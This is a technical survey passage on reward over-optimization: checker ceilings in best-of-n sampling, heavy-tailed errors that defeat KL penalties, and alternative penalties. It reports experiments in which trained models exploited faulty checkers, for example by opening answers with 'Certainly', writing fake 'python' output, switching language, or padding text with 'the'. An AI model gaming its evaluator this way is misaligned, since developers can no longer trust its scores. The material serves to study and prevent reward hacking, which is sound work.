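Hard-to-check answers lower this ceiling when they make up a large share of the top scores. Suppose a policy is right half the time, and the checker judges nine answers in ten correctly, giving 0.9 to right ones and 0.1 to wrong ones. It can't judge the rest, so it gives each a random score of 1 or 0. The highest-scoring of five answers is right 86% of the time. With 20 answers, this falls to 68%, because they usually include at least one with a score of 1. With 100, accuracy is back to 50%, the policy's rate without any checker. The ceiling is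 this low because s is 1.

Dorner and colleagues prove that such a decline can't happen under rejection sampling if the ROC curve is concave, which means a higher score is always at least as strong evidence of a right answer. The checker in this example violates that condition, since a score of 1 is weaker evidence than 0.9.

They also prove that the ceiling can't be predicted from results with small samples. Early gains depend on the other end of the curve, which shows how well the checker rejects the worst answers. Two checkers can therefore give the same accuracy up to some budget, after which one stops improving while the other approaches perfect accuracy. When the small model Qwen3-1.7B answered one school-level mathematics question, different checkers gave similar accuracy at first and then diverged in this way.

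This impossibility result covers the worst case, in which nobody knows anything else about the checker. Forecasts that model the checker's errors can do better. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) tested such a forecast with a simulated checker. The forecast used 32 trial answers to predict accuracy at up to 8,192 and missed by 1.9 percentage points on average, compared with 7.6 for a simple power-law curve. When a real language-model checker picked the top-scoring fix for a software bug, the power law was more accurate, with an error of 1.58 points compared with the forecast's 3.28.

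The ceiling also matters for training. Dorner and colleagues show that as the KL penalty goes to zero, the best policy for a given reward approaches the distribution that rejection sampling produces. A policy trained to that point on a pass/fail checker would produce only answers that pass, in the same relative proportions as the starting policy, so its accuracy would equal that of the accepted answers.

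### Abstaining and penalizing uncertainty

An evaluator could avoid much of this harm by declining to score answers it can't judge, or developers could lower the scores of answers it is unsure about. In the example with two kinds of answer, both methods work well if somebody knows which answers are hard to check. Keeping the top 1.05% by raw approval gives a mean quality of 1.14. Discarding the hard answers first and then keeping the same number gives 2.56, close to the 2.65 a perfect evaluator would get. Multiplying each score by its own k, as in Smith and Winkler's correction, does as well as discarding.

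Subtracting a fixed penalty helps less. Suppose the developers lower each score by one standard deviation of its error, so an easy answer loses 0.2 and a hard one loses 2. Mean quality is then 2.15 among answers that still score above 2, 1.98 among those above 3, and 1.47 among those above 4. Over-optimization starts later but still happens, because the overestimate grows with the score. A hard answer with an approval score of 6 is overrated by 4.8 points on average, and the penalty removes only 2.

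The developers also have to recognize the hard answers. Suppose they discard 90% of the hard answers and mistake the rest for easy ones, so that about one in 90 of the remaining answers is hard to check. Mean quality above thresholds of 1, 2, 3 and 4 is then 1.46, 2.17, 2.27 and 1.28. At the highest threshold, nine in ten of the selected answers are hard ones that the developers missed. Selection favors answers whose uncertainty is underestimated, just as it favors answers whose quality is overestimated. Developers often estimate uncertainty from disagreement among several reward models, but this misses the mistakes that all the models make.

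Real checkers are also sometimes biased, not just imprecise. When Qwen2.5-72B accepted 83% of a stronger model's wrong answers, its errors ran mostly in one direction. A checker may see no reason to doubt a consistent argument built on an overlooked case, and then it won't abstain.

Abstaining has drawbacks even when it works. The example assumed that answers that are hard to judge are no better than easy ones, but an original proof may be both better and harder to check than a routine one. If training treats an abstention as a failure, the policy learns to avoid original proofs. If training leaves those answers out, it neither rewards nor discourages them. When the evaluator abstains on whole prompts, the policy gets no training signal from the hardest problems, where it may have the most to learn.

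Gupta and Joshi summarize two experiments that suggest it's better to use uncertain verdicts cautiously than to discard answers because of them. In both, policies train on their own majority answers. In the first, a checker was right about only 25% to 39% of the answers it accepted. Weighting votes by its verdicts improved on plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and test, while using the verdicts to discard answers made training worse. In the second, researchers obtained correct labels for 20% of the problems. The labels prevented training from collapsing when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

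If each rating's error is independent, developers can instead collect more ratings for the hard answers and average them. Reducing the error's standard deviation from 2.0 to 0.2 takes 100 ratings per answer, so this is practical only for a small share of outputs.

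## Heavy-tailed errors and the limits of the KL penalty

In the earlier example of training with a KL penalty, mean quality kept rising as the penalty weakened, even though some answers were hard to judge. That result depended on the errors being normally distributed, which makes extreme scores so rare that a policy can reach them only by moving far from its starting point, and the penalty discourages that. When extreme scores are more common, a policy can reach a very high average score with almost no KL divergence, and quality may not improve at all.

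### Light and heavy tails

A heavy tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. One example is a power law in which a score exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for x ≥ 1. Normal and exponential tails are light.

Kwa and colleagues prove six theorems about how the two kinds of tail respond to optimization. The first starts from any heavy-tailed distribution of scores with a finite mean. Choose a constant c and a threshold t, and raise the total probability of outputs scoring above t to c/t, multiplying all their probabilities by the same factor. Since each of these outputs scores more than t, together they add at least c to the mean. If q is their original probability, the divergence is roughly

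KL ≈ (c/t) · log( (c/t) / q )

As t rises, the outputs become rarer and the logarithm grows. Under a heavy tail, it grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero. If q is e^(−t), the logarithm grows about as fast as t, and the divergence approaches c nats. Under a normal tail, the divergence grows without limit.

The table applies this construction to the 1/x³ power law with c = 10. Outputs above t score 1.5t on average under this law, so the gain approaches 15 rather than 10.

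| Threshold (t) | Original share above t | New share above t | Gain in mean approval | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 14.8 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 15.0 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10¹² | 0.1% | 15.0 | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 15.0 | 0.0003 |

The policy in the last row gives an extreme output once in 100,000 answers. Someone who reads 1,000 of its answers has a 99% chance of seeing no extreme outputs.

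The third theorem extends the result from distributions of scores to language models. A language model writes one token at a time, and the reward model's score depends only on the finished text. One can therefore choose token probabilities that give the model any distribution over texts, including the one in the construction.

### What a small divergence guarantees under light tails

The second theorem covers light tails, for which a small KL divergence allows only a small gain. The best-known version of this bound applies to *sub-Gaussian* scores, whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ:

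gain in mean ≤ σ √(2 KL)

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) quote a closely related form of this bound in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. It follows from a general inequality which, for sub-Gaussian scores, limits the gain to KL/λ + λσ²/2 for every positive λ. This limit is smallest at λ = √(2 KL)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 KL). A divergence of 0.5 nats therefore allows a gain of at most one standard deviation, and 8 nats allows at most four. Best-of-100 sampling has a divergence of 3.62 nats, which allows a gain of at most 2.69 standard deviations; with normally distributed scores, it gains 2.51.

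The bound applies to any quantity with light tails, including true quality. If quality has a standard normal distribution under the starting policy, the four policies in the table can change its mean by at most 1.45, 0.55, 0.20 and 0.02. Approval rises by about 15 in each case, so nearly all of the gain must be error. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*, which they define as very high approval with quality no better than the starting policy's.

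A low KL divergence therefore also limits how far mean quality can fall, provided quality has a light lower tail. If a few very rare outputs do enormous harm, the first theorem applies to the lower tail, and a policy with a tiny KL divergence could produce those outputs often enough to lower mean quality sharply.

One can also apply the bound to the error. The gain in quality is the gain in approval minus the gain in error, so

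gain in quality ≥ gain in approval − σ_X √(2 KL)

where σ_X is the error's sub-Gaussian scale. This doesn't require the error to be independent of quality. In the earlier best-of-100 example with equally large quality and error, approval rose by 3.55, and the bound guarantees that at least 0.86 of this was quality. The actual figure was 1.77. The guarantee that Laidlaw and colleagues derive from correlation alone turned negative at 13 candidates in the same example, so knowing that the errors have light tails makes a large difference.

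σ_X must describe the tail of the error distribution rather than the typical error. In the example where one answer in ten was hard to check, the errors had an overall standard deviation of 0.66, but the hard answers raised σ_X to 2. With that value, the bound gives no guarantee for answers selected with an approval above 3.

Under stronger assumptions, the fourth theorem shows that mean quality grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. It assumes that quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and that quality has no upper limit. The best policy reweights outputs by e^(U/β), which splits, as in the earlier example, into one factor for quality and one for error. Because quality and error are independent, quality rises exactly as much as it would with a perfect evaluator and the same β. Strictly, the tails must fall faster than every exponential. If approval has a tail of e^(−x),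 there is no best policy once β is 1 or less, because the penalized score can increase without limit.

### Keeping only outputs above a threshold

The remaining two theorems show that heavy-tailed error can also cause problems when optimization doesn't use KL divergence. They concern a simpler method, which keeps only outputs whose approval exceeds a rising threshold. If the error is independent of quality and has a much heavier tail than quality does, the mean quality of the remaining outputs eventually returns to its starting level. The error must also be subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed. When the sum of two independent errors of this type is very large, it is almost always because one of them is very large.

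Suppose approval is the sum of quality and an independent error, where quality is standard normal and the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³. Mean quality is about 1.3 among outputs with approval above 3, but it falls to about 0.8 when the threshold is 5, 0.3 when it is 10 and 0.15 when it is 20.

Quality stops mattering because it hardly improves an output's chance of passing a high threshold. To reach an approval of 20, an output of average quality needs an error above 20, which has a probability of 1 in 8,000. An output with a quality of 3 needs an error above 17, which has a probability of about 1 in 4,900. Its chance is only about 1.6 times as high, and outputs that good are rare, so nearly all the outputs that pass are ordinary ones with a huge error. If the error were standard normal, an output with a quality of 3 would be more than 10²⁴ times as likely to pass as an average one.

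The sixth theorem covers this second case. It shows that if the chance of an error above x + 1 becomes negligible compared with the chance of one above x as x grows, mean quality among outputs that pass grows without limit as the threshold rises. An exponential tail falls between the two results. With an error tail of e^(−x), each extra point of quality multiplies an output's chance of passing by e, however high the threshold. If quality is standard normal across all outputs, the mean among those that pass levels off at 1.

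Kwa and colleagues checked the pattern by simulating best-of-n sampling with up to 65,536 candidates. They gave quality twice the standard deviation of the error whenever the error had a finite one. With normal errors, quality kept rising as the number of candidates grew. With heavy-tailed lognormal and Student t errors, it rose at first, then began to decline at around 100 to 1,000 candidates in five of six cases and much later in the sixth. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite mean, selection never produced a clear improvement.

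*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing a measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Independent heavy-tailed error leads to the weak form in the limit because quality returns to its starting level, although stopping near the peak in quality would have given a better result.

### What the theorems leave open

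The first and third theorems prove only that bad policies exist, and training may not find them. With a fixed penalty weight and heavy-tailed approval, the penalized score has no maximum, so there is no optimal policy to identify as the result of training. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that approval and KL divergence will both grow without limit, in which case quality might grow as well.

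They expect worse results when developers hold the divergence near a target, as some implementations do by adjusting β during training. For example, a policy with a budget of 0.5 nats gains at most 1 point if it uses the whole budget to improve quality that follows a standard normal distribution. If it instead uses the budget on outputs above 1,000 under the 1/x³ law, it can produce them about 3% of the time and gain about 50 points of approval.

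At a threshold of one million, the policy can still produce extreme outputs about 1.4% of the time, and approval rises by about 21,000. Raising the threshold hardly reduces how often the policy can produce these outputs, so approval rises far more when none of the KL budget goes to quality.

Kwa and colleagues also tested this in training, with deliberately heavy-tailed errors. They trained Pythia 1B, a small open model, with a divergence target of 0.5. They used a reward model's score as a stand-in for true quality, and the evaluator added a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later it filled its answers with the word, and approval passed one billion. The experiment shows that training can find such a policy when the bonus is easy to trigger, but not that real reward models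 contain such bonuses.

The favorable results, the fourth and sixth theorems, assume that error is independent of quality, which doesn't seem to be true of real errors. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error is unbiased at every level of quality and still limits the gain. Quality is standard normal. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when quality lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. At high thresholds, almost all the outputs that pass come from the range with errors, so their mean quality can't exceed 1 in the limit. The paper gives this limit as 0, but it should be 1, because within that range better outputs need a smaller error to pass.

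Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and report that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both quality and the error have light tails. That can't hold for every kind of dependence, because if the error is −2V, it has a light tail whenever quality does, but approval equals −V and optimizing approval steadily lowers quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi also give an example in which over-optimization occurs with a heavy-tailed error that isn't independent of quality.

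Even when errors have light tails, selecting for high scores can favor bad outputs if their scores vary more than those of good ones. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano and Ishibashi (2026) treat selection as a competition between the upper tails of the score distributions for correct and incorrect answers. Suppose correct and incorrect answers are equally common and both have normally distributed scores, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct answers and mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for incorrect ones. Among answers scoring above 2, both kinds are still equally common, but above 5, incorrect answers outnumber correct ones by nearly 200 to 1.

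### Measurements of reward-model tails

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts were approximately normally distributed.

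Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to interpret. They had a heavier tail than a normal distribution and included an outlier. The researchers used the Hill estimator, which measures the spread of the largest scores on a logarithmic scale and should settle at a positive value if the tail is a power law. The estimate was about 0.20 for the highest scores but fluctuated when lower scores were included. The researchers judged the results consistent with a light tail, and gave more weight to the Llama texts because a chat model is a more realistic starting policy than random tokens.

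Because sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, the researchers also searched for high-scoring sequences with an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. The best sequence scored only about 2.2, and Llama's log-probability of generating it was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, and its mean score would rise by less than 0.03. Keeping the best of 1.7 million samples produces about the same divergence.

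These results make catastrophic Goodhart unlikely for ordinary outputs of those models, but they can't exclude rare extreme scores. A sample of 16,000 texts has a 98% chance of missing an output that occurs once in a million, and the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The researchers also measured approval, not error. Approval could in principle be light-tailed even when error is heavy-tailed, if quality happened to offset the error, though the researchers consider this unlikely.

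Later work mostly agrees about ordinary text. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) finds that reward distributions for various prompts and models often have skewed main bodies, but upper tails that closely match a normal distribution's. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) applies the Hill estimator to each prompt separately, but its scores lie between 0 and 1. Its tail index therefore describes how much probability lies close to the maximum score, and such a "heavy" tail doesn't imply the unlimited errors that Kwa and colleagues' theorem needs.

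Zhang and colleagues got a different result from a deliberate attack. They trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B to attack a larger reward model by sending it token sequences directly, whether or not they formed meaningful text. With a KL penalty, the scores developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. This shows that a reward model with well-behaved scores on ordinary text can give abnormally high scores to other inputs, and that training can find those inputs. It doesn't establish the conditions of the first theorem, because those concern the tail under the starting policy, and because a tail can be heavier than normal and still be light.

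### Bounded scores

The simplest remedy is to limit the score of each output, for example by clipping. Scores that lie between −B and B are sub-Gaussian with σ = B, so a small KL divergence again allows only a small gain. Kwa and colleagues note that clipping would have prevented the runaway scores in their training experiment.

The limit has to apply to each output's score rather than to the average. If developers maximize a bounded function of the policy's mean score minus the KL divergence, a heavy tail still allows the mean to become arbitrarily high. Once the function is nearly at its maximum, further gains come only from reducing the divergence, which favors the policies in the first theorem.

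Clipping can also discard information. A stock-trading system should account for rare, very large gains and losses, but clipping gives a large loss and a ruinous one the same reward if both are past the limit. In language-model training, two answers above the limit get the same score even if one is excellent and the other is a string that exploits the reward model. A bounded score doesn't guarantee quality either. If a pass/fail checker accepts any answer containing "Certainly", its score never exceeds 1, but a policy can still get the maximum score with wrong answers.

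### Chi-squared penalties

Another remedy is to penalize the χ² divergence, which depends on the average of π/π₀, whereas the KL divergence is the average of its logarithm. An output that becomes a million times as likely counts as 13.8 in the KL average and as a million in the χ² average.

In the table of power-law policies, the KL divergence falls from 1.06 to 0.0003 nats while χ² rises from 10,000 to 100 million. A gain in mean approval can't exceed √χ² times the standard deviation of the scores under the starting policy. The 1/x³ law has a standard deviation of 0.87, so raising its mean by 15 requires a χ² divergence of at least 300. If the standard deviation is infinite, as it is for a tail of 1/x², the bound sets no limit on the gain.

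Even with a limit on approval, we don't know how much of any gain is quality. The earlier guarantee from Laidlaw and colleagues covers quality, but only if approval rises enough relative to the χ² divergence, and they show that it's difficult to ensure an improvement in general. The recommended penalty strength depends on r, the correlation between approval and quality. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, gives this strength as the standard deviation of approval times √(1 − r²). Developers can estimate r only if they can measure true quality on a sample of outputs.

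For systems that act over many steps, the effect of the penalty also depends on whether it compares individual actions or the situations they lead to. In a simulation where a policy gives insulin to diabetes patients, Laidlaw and colleagues found that slightly lower doses at each step could lead to very different glucose levels over time. The starting policy had a true reward of −72.6 (in thousands). Optimizing the proxy with a χ² penalty on actions gave −74.8, while a penalty on the resulting states and actions gave −47.6. For a chatbot that writes a single answer, the two penalties are equivalent.

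*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) proves a different guarantee for a method that trains a policy directly on preference pairs with combined χ² and KL penalties. If true rewards run from 0 to R, the best policy under a KL penalty alone can multiply an output's probability by up to about e^(R/β). Under the combined penalty, the limit is about 1 + R/β. With R/β = 10, the limits are about 22,000 for KL alone and 11 for the combined penalty.

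Their theorem limits how far the trained policy's true reward can fall short of any comparison policy's. With n preference pairs, the shortfall is at most proportional to √(C/n), where C is the average of π/π₀ under the comparison policy. A policy that stays close to the starting one has a small C and needs little data to match. The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded, that the policies available to training include the best one under the penalty, and that raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry model applied to the true reward. The guarantee therefore covers errors from having too few comparisons. If raters consistently prefer longer answers, that preference counts as part of the true reward under these assumptions, and more data reinforces it.

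### Rényi penalties

Zhang and colleagues propose the Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable order α:

D_α = log( average of (π/π₀)^α under π₀ ) / (α − 1)

The Rényi divergence D_α approaches KL divergence as α approaches 1, and D₂ equals log(1 + χ²). Higher orders penalize large increases in probability more heavily. Under a limit on KL divergence, the best policy multiplies each output's probability by an exponential function of its score. Under a limit on D₂, it usually multiplies the probability by the amount by which the score exceeds some threshold, and drops outputs below that threshold. The multiplier for an output 10 points above the threshold is then 10 times the multiplier for an output 1 point above it. With a multiplier of e^U, where U is the score, the ratio would be about 8,100.

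Their theorem bounds the gain in approval for tails that shrink at least as fast as e^(−(x/K)^θ), where K sets the scale and values of θ below 1 correspond to heavy tails. The bound grows with the divergence D_α raised to the power 1/θ, so heavier tails permit larger gains, but the bound is finite for any fixed divergence.

This guarantee doesn't cover power laws, whose tails are heavier than any in this family. It also contains constants that don't shrink with the divergence, so with θ = 0.5 and α = 2 it permits a gain of more than eight times the scale of the scores even if the policy hasn't changed. It therefore rules out unlimited gains but doesn't show that small changes to the policy have small effects. It also covers only approval, so quality could fall even when the guarantee holds.

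Zhang and colleagues prove a similar limit for best-of-n sampling, which can't multiply any output's probability by more than n. Approval then grows no faster than a power of log n. That limit isn't enough to protect quality, which fell under best-of-n with several heavy-tailed errors in simulations by Kwa and colleagues, even though approval stayed finite.

To test the penalties, Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on a small reward model and used a larger one's scores as a stand-in for true quality. They made the training scores heavy-tailed by raising them to powers of up to 10 while keeping their signs. At the eighth power, scores of 2 and 3 become 256 and 6,561. The larger model's score rose and then collapsed with the KL penalty, but usually rose and leveled off with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10. The penalties differed in the same way under the token-sequence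 attack.

The experiments don't show that the type of penalty made the difference, because Zhang and colleagues used the same weight, β = 1, for every order. The Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, so the same weight gives a stronger penalty at higher orders. A larger β might have made the KL runs more stable too. A fairer test would tune each penalty separately, as Laidlaw and colleagues did. In their language-model experiment, the χ² penalty beat the KL penalty by less than the variation between the KL runs, although they had not made the reward heavy-tailed.

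## Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Even when a checker can only pass or fail an output, a policy can learn to produce more of the wrong outputs that pass. The checker then becomes less accurate during training, even though nobody has changed it.

A policy can greatly raise the rate of a systematic error by learning to trigger it, while random flips occur at the same rate whatever the policy does. Suppose a checker's only mistake is to pass any answer containing a certain word, and 2% of wrong answers contain it. Its Youden index J, which is 1 minus the false positive rate and the false negative rate, is 0.98. If the policy starts using the word in every answer, the false positive rate rises to 100% and J falls to zero. The theory that random errors slow training without changing where it ends requires J to stay positive, and measuring J before training can't show whether it will.

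### How two corrupted states can mislead an agent

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) is an older formal treatment of such errors. In its model, an agent moves among a finite number of states, each with a true reward between 0 and 1. A corruption function, which can differ from state to state, turns the true reward into the one the agent observes. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so it observes the maximum reward there. The measure of failure is regret, which is how much less true reward the agent gets than an agent that knows the true rewards.

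If any kind of corruption is possible, no agent can be sure of doing well. For every world, there is another in which each true reward r is replaced by 1 − r and the corruption is adjusted so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent behaves the same way in both worlds, so the more true reward it gets in one, the less it gets in the other. Everitt and colleagues use this symmetry to prove that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

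Their second result is more surprising, because it holds under assumptions that make the agent's task easy. The agent can reach any state and stay there, at least half of the states that might be corrupt have a true reward of at least 0.5, and only two are corrupt. Suppose there are 100 such states. The agent explores them all and settles in the one with the highest observed reward, which is corrupt and has a true reward of 0.01. The other corrupt state has a true reward of 1 but the lowest observed reward. The agent therefore earns 0.01 per step when it could earn 1, although 98 of the 100 observed rewards are accurate.

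An agent that knows about corruption and tries to maximize expected true reward does just as badly, for nearly any prior beliefs, because it cannot tell from its observations whether the best-looking state really is the best.

Nothing contradicts the false reward because the agent learns about a state's reward only while in that state. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true rewards if it can also observe each state from elsewhere. It needs either one viewpoint known to be safe or more than 2q viewpoints when at most q are corrupt, so that a majority vote is always right. With two corrupt states, five viewpoints are enough. This remedy suits a faulty sensor in the shower, where the error depends on the agent's location, but not a rater who overrates long answers wherever they appear. Everitt and colleagues suggest that systematic human errors need different assumptions.

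These are worst-case results for agents that explore every state, whereas a language model samples only a tiny fraction of its possible outputs.

### Injected errors in an arithmetic task

The best controlled evidence on which errors a policy finds, and what happens then, comes from Egashira and colleagues. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers. Training ran for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, on 64 new problems per step and four answers per problem. An altered checker supplied the rewards while an exact one recorded true accuracy. They then tested each trained model on 500 further problems, with these results for a single attempt:

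| Checker used in training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes answers containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
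| Passes answers containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random flips in the evaluator's verdicts and systematic false rejections mostly delayed learning. The delay could still leave a performance gap at the end of the run, as it did for OLMo when the evaluator randomly rejected half of its correct answers.

In the most extreme test of false rejections, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen then learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language-detection software. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

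False rejections and false approvals give the policy opposite incentives. When a checker fails right answers that have a certain feature, the policy gets more reward by giving right answers without it, so the checker's error rate falls. The error rate rises when the checker passes wrong answers that have a certain feature, because the policy gets more reward by producing that feature. However, if a checker fails every answer in some domain, the policy can't avoid the false rejections and gets no signal there.

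With the 10% tolerance, nearly all wrong answers were passing by about step 50. Almost every answer in a group then had the same score, so there was little left to learn from and accuracy leveled off. Egashira and colleagues call this a plateau, and they use "collapse" for cases where true accuracy eventually falls, as it did with "python".

The plateaus may reflect less learning than the table suggests. Sampling less randomly raises the untrained Qwen model's accuracy from 20.6% to 53.3%, so some of the gain to 64.3% may come from more consistent output rather than better arithmetic.

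The broad pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model trained for 250 steps.

### Why one trigger word did far more damage than another

Both trigger words guarantee approval, but they led the models to write different kinds of answers. When the trigger was "Certainly", the models opened with that word and then worked through the sum, mostly correctly. When it was "python", they wrote something resembling a program, followed by an arbitrary number presented as its output. They could have added "python" to an ordinary solution instead, but the checker would not have scored that any higher.

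Suppose ordinary answers are right, and pass, 20% of the time, while answers containing the trigger always pass. Training then favors the trigger even if the answers that contain it are never right. Once all answers contain it, they all score 1, and accuracy tends to stay near that of the answering habit that accompanied the trigger.

Egashira and colleagues measure this association with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger t:

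C(t) = (1/|S_t|) Σ A*(y), summed over the outputs y in S_t

S_t is the set of outputs that contain the trigger, and A*(y) is the advantage that output y would have under the exact checker. The trigger's conditional advantage is the mean of A*(y) over S_t, and it is positive when outputs with the trigger are better than average. For example, if one answer in a group of four is right, it has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has −0.58. A phrase that appears in the right answer and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of +0.58 in that group, and a phrase that appears in two wrong answers has −0.58.

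To test whether this quantity predicts the outcome, they trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a checker that passed any answer containing a different three-word phrase. The phrases initially appeared in 5% to 15% of answers. Four of the runs show the typical outcomes:

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
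| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Frequent phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. For example, "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. Frequent phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau. Rarer phrases with a positive conditional advantage also tended to cause a plateau, because they became more common as the model learned to give right answers. Rarer phrases with a negative conditional advantage disappeared, and training went much as it would with an exact checker.

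A "rare" phrase that appears in 5% of answers still comes up about 13 times in each training step, so these runs don't show what happens with a trigger that occurs once in 10,000 answers. The nearest evidence is that the faulty checker had no effect on an instruction-tuned Qwen model that never wrote "python" during training.

That model also did worse than the base models with other triggers. It reached a much lower plateau with "Certainly", and it collapsed under every tolerance tested except the smallest, 0.01%. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the model could already give nearly right answers, so rewarding those answers didn't encourage improvement. The same checker can therefore cause a plateau with one policy and a collapse with another.

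Conditional advantage is more useful for explaining an outcome than for forecasting one, because developers can calculate it only if they already know the trigger and have true verdicts on a sample of answers. A language-model judge may have many triggers that nobody has found.

### Lower error rates that did more harm

A checker with fewer false approvals can produce a worse policy. Egashira and colleagues halved the tolerance interval, so that the checker accepted answers that were slightly too high but not slightly too low, or the reverse. The new checker passed strictly fewer wrong answers, but both models did worse with it, especially OLMo. The one-sided interval seems to have pushed the models towards consistent over- or underestimates, whereas accepting mistakes in both directions favors neither. This resembles the earlier finding that errors do more damage to a batch update when they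 share a direction.

By contrast, making a trigger work less often helped a great deal. When "python" earned a false approval 80% of the time instead of always, training was much slower but didn't collapse completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first but began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither model exploited the trigger, and training was only slightly delayed.

The theory of random flips offers an explanation. If every answer contains the trigger and wrong answers pass with probability q, J is 1 − q. At q = 100% the scores contain no information about correctness, but J is 0.2 at 80% and 0.5 at 50%, so the policy can still learn to be right. An ordinary attempt also becomes the better choice once its accuracy exceeds q, which is impossible if the trigger always works. Gupta and Joshi instead attribute the result at 50% to a conditional advantage that is too low. That can't be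 the reason, because conditional advantage uses the exact checker's verdicts, so it doesn't depend on how often the faulty checker approves the trigger.

Errors can also interact. When a checker both rejected English answers and approved answers containing "Certainly", Qwen switched to Chinese and so stopped writing "Certainly", and the errors only delayed its training. OLMo collapsed completely under the same errors.

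### Occasional use of an exact checker

If developers have an exact checker but can't run it at every step, they can alternate it with a less accurate one. Using the exact checker every tenth step was enough to turn the plateaus into delays. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step. When it was used less often, training still collapsed, but slightly more slowly.

In most cases the models kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then passed every answer, so nearly all the learning came from steps that used the exact checker. The false positive rate still rose to 100% because every wrong answer passed, but by then few answers were wrong. Developers who monitor how often a trigger appears could therefore mistake a recovering policy for a failing one.

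### Patterned errors without a reusable trigger

Many real errors have a pattern but no trigger that works on more than one problem. If an answer key lists 12 where the right answer is 15, a policy can learn to answer 12 to that problem, but this doesn't increase its reward on other problems.

To study such errors, Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, took a dataset whose answer key consisted of supposedly wrong answers written by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They found that some of these answers were correct, because the original key listed only one of several valid answers or the software didn't recognize two forms of the same answer as equivalent. They removed these cases, which made up 16.4% of the data, leaving 12,769 problems with wrong keys.

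After training on these problems, the same Qwen model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct keys, and 8.5 and 10.0 points lower on two other sets of competition problems. It did no better than when it was rewarded for any answer in the required format. The loss grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

When the answer key is wrong, right answers always fail and one wrong answer passes. J is therefore negative on those problems, and the theory of random flips predicts that wrong answers will displace right ones. Zhu and Kang do report that the model readily exploited its earlier mistakes. But on new problems its accuracy with one attempt was still higher than the untrained model's, presumably because the mistakes had no common feature for it to reproduce. With several attempts at each problem, though, it solved up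 to 6.1% fewer problems than before training.

Errors that offer no reusable trigger can still do serious harm. Training with random whole numbers in place of the answer keys left accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's.

Zhu and Kang also measured the effect of human errors in training data. They checked 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries and found errors in 372. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

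The researchers consider earlier claims that training tolerates noise invalid, partly because the "wrong" labels in one well-known experiment included right answers, and partly because randomly flipped labels differ from a fixed answer key that contains errors. The second reason limits what the random-flip experiments show but doesn't refute them. Gupta and Joshi observe that the two sides studied different kinds of noise. This difference matters in practice because a correction designed for random errors failed on the fixed keys even when the researchers supplied the true error rates.

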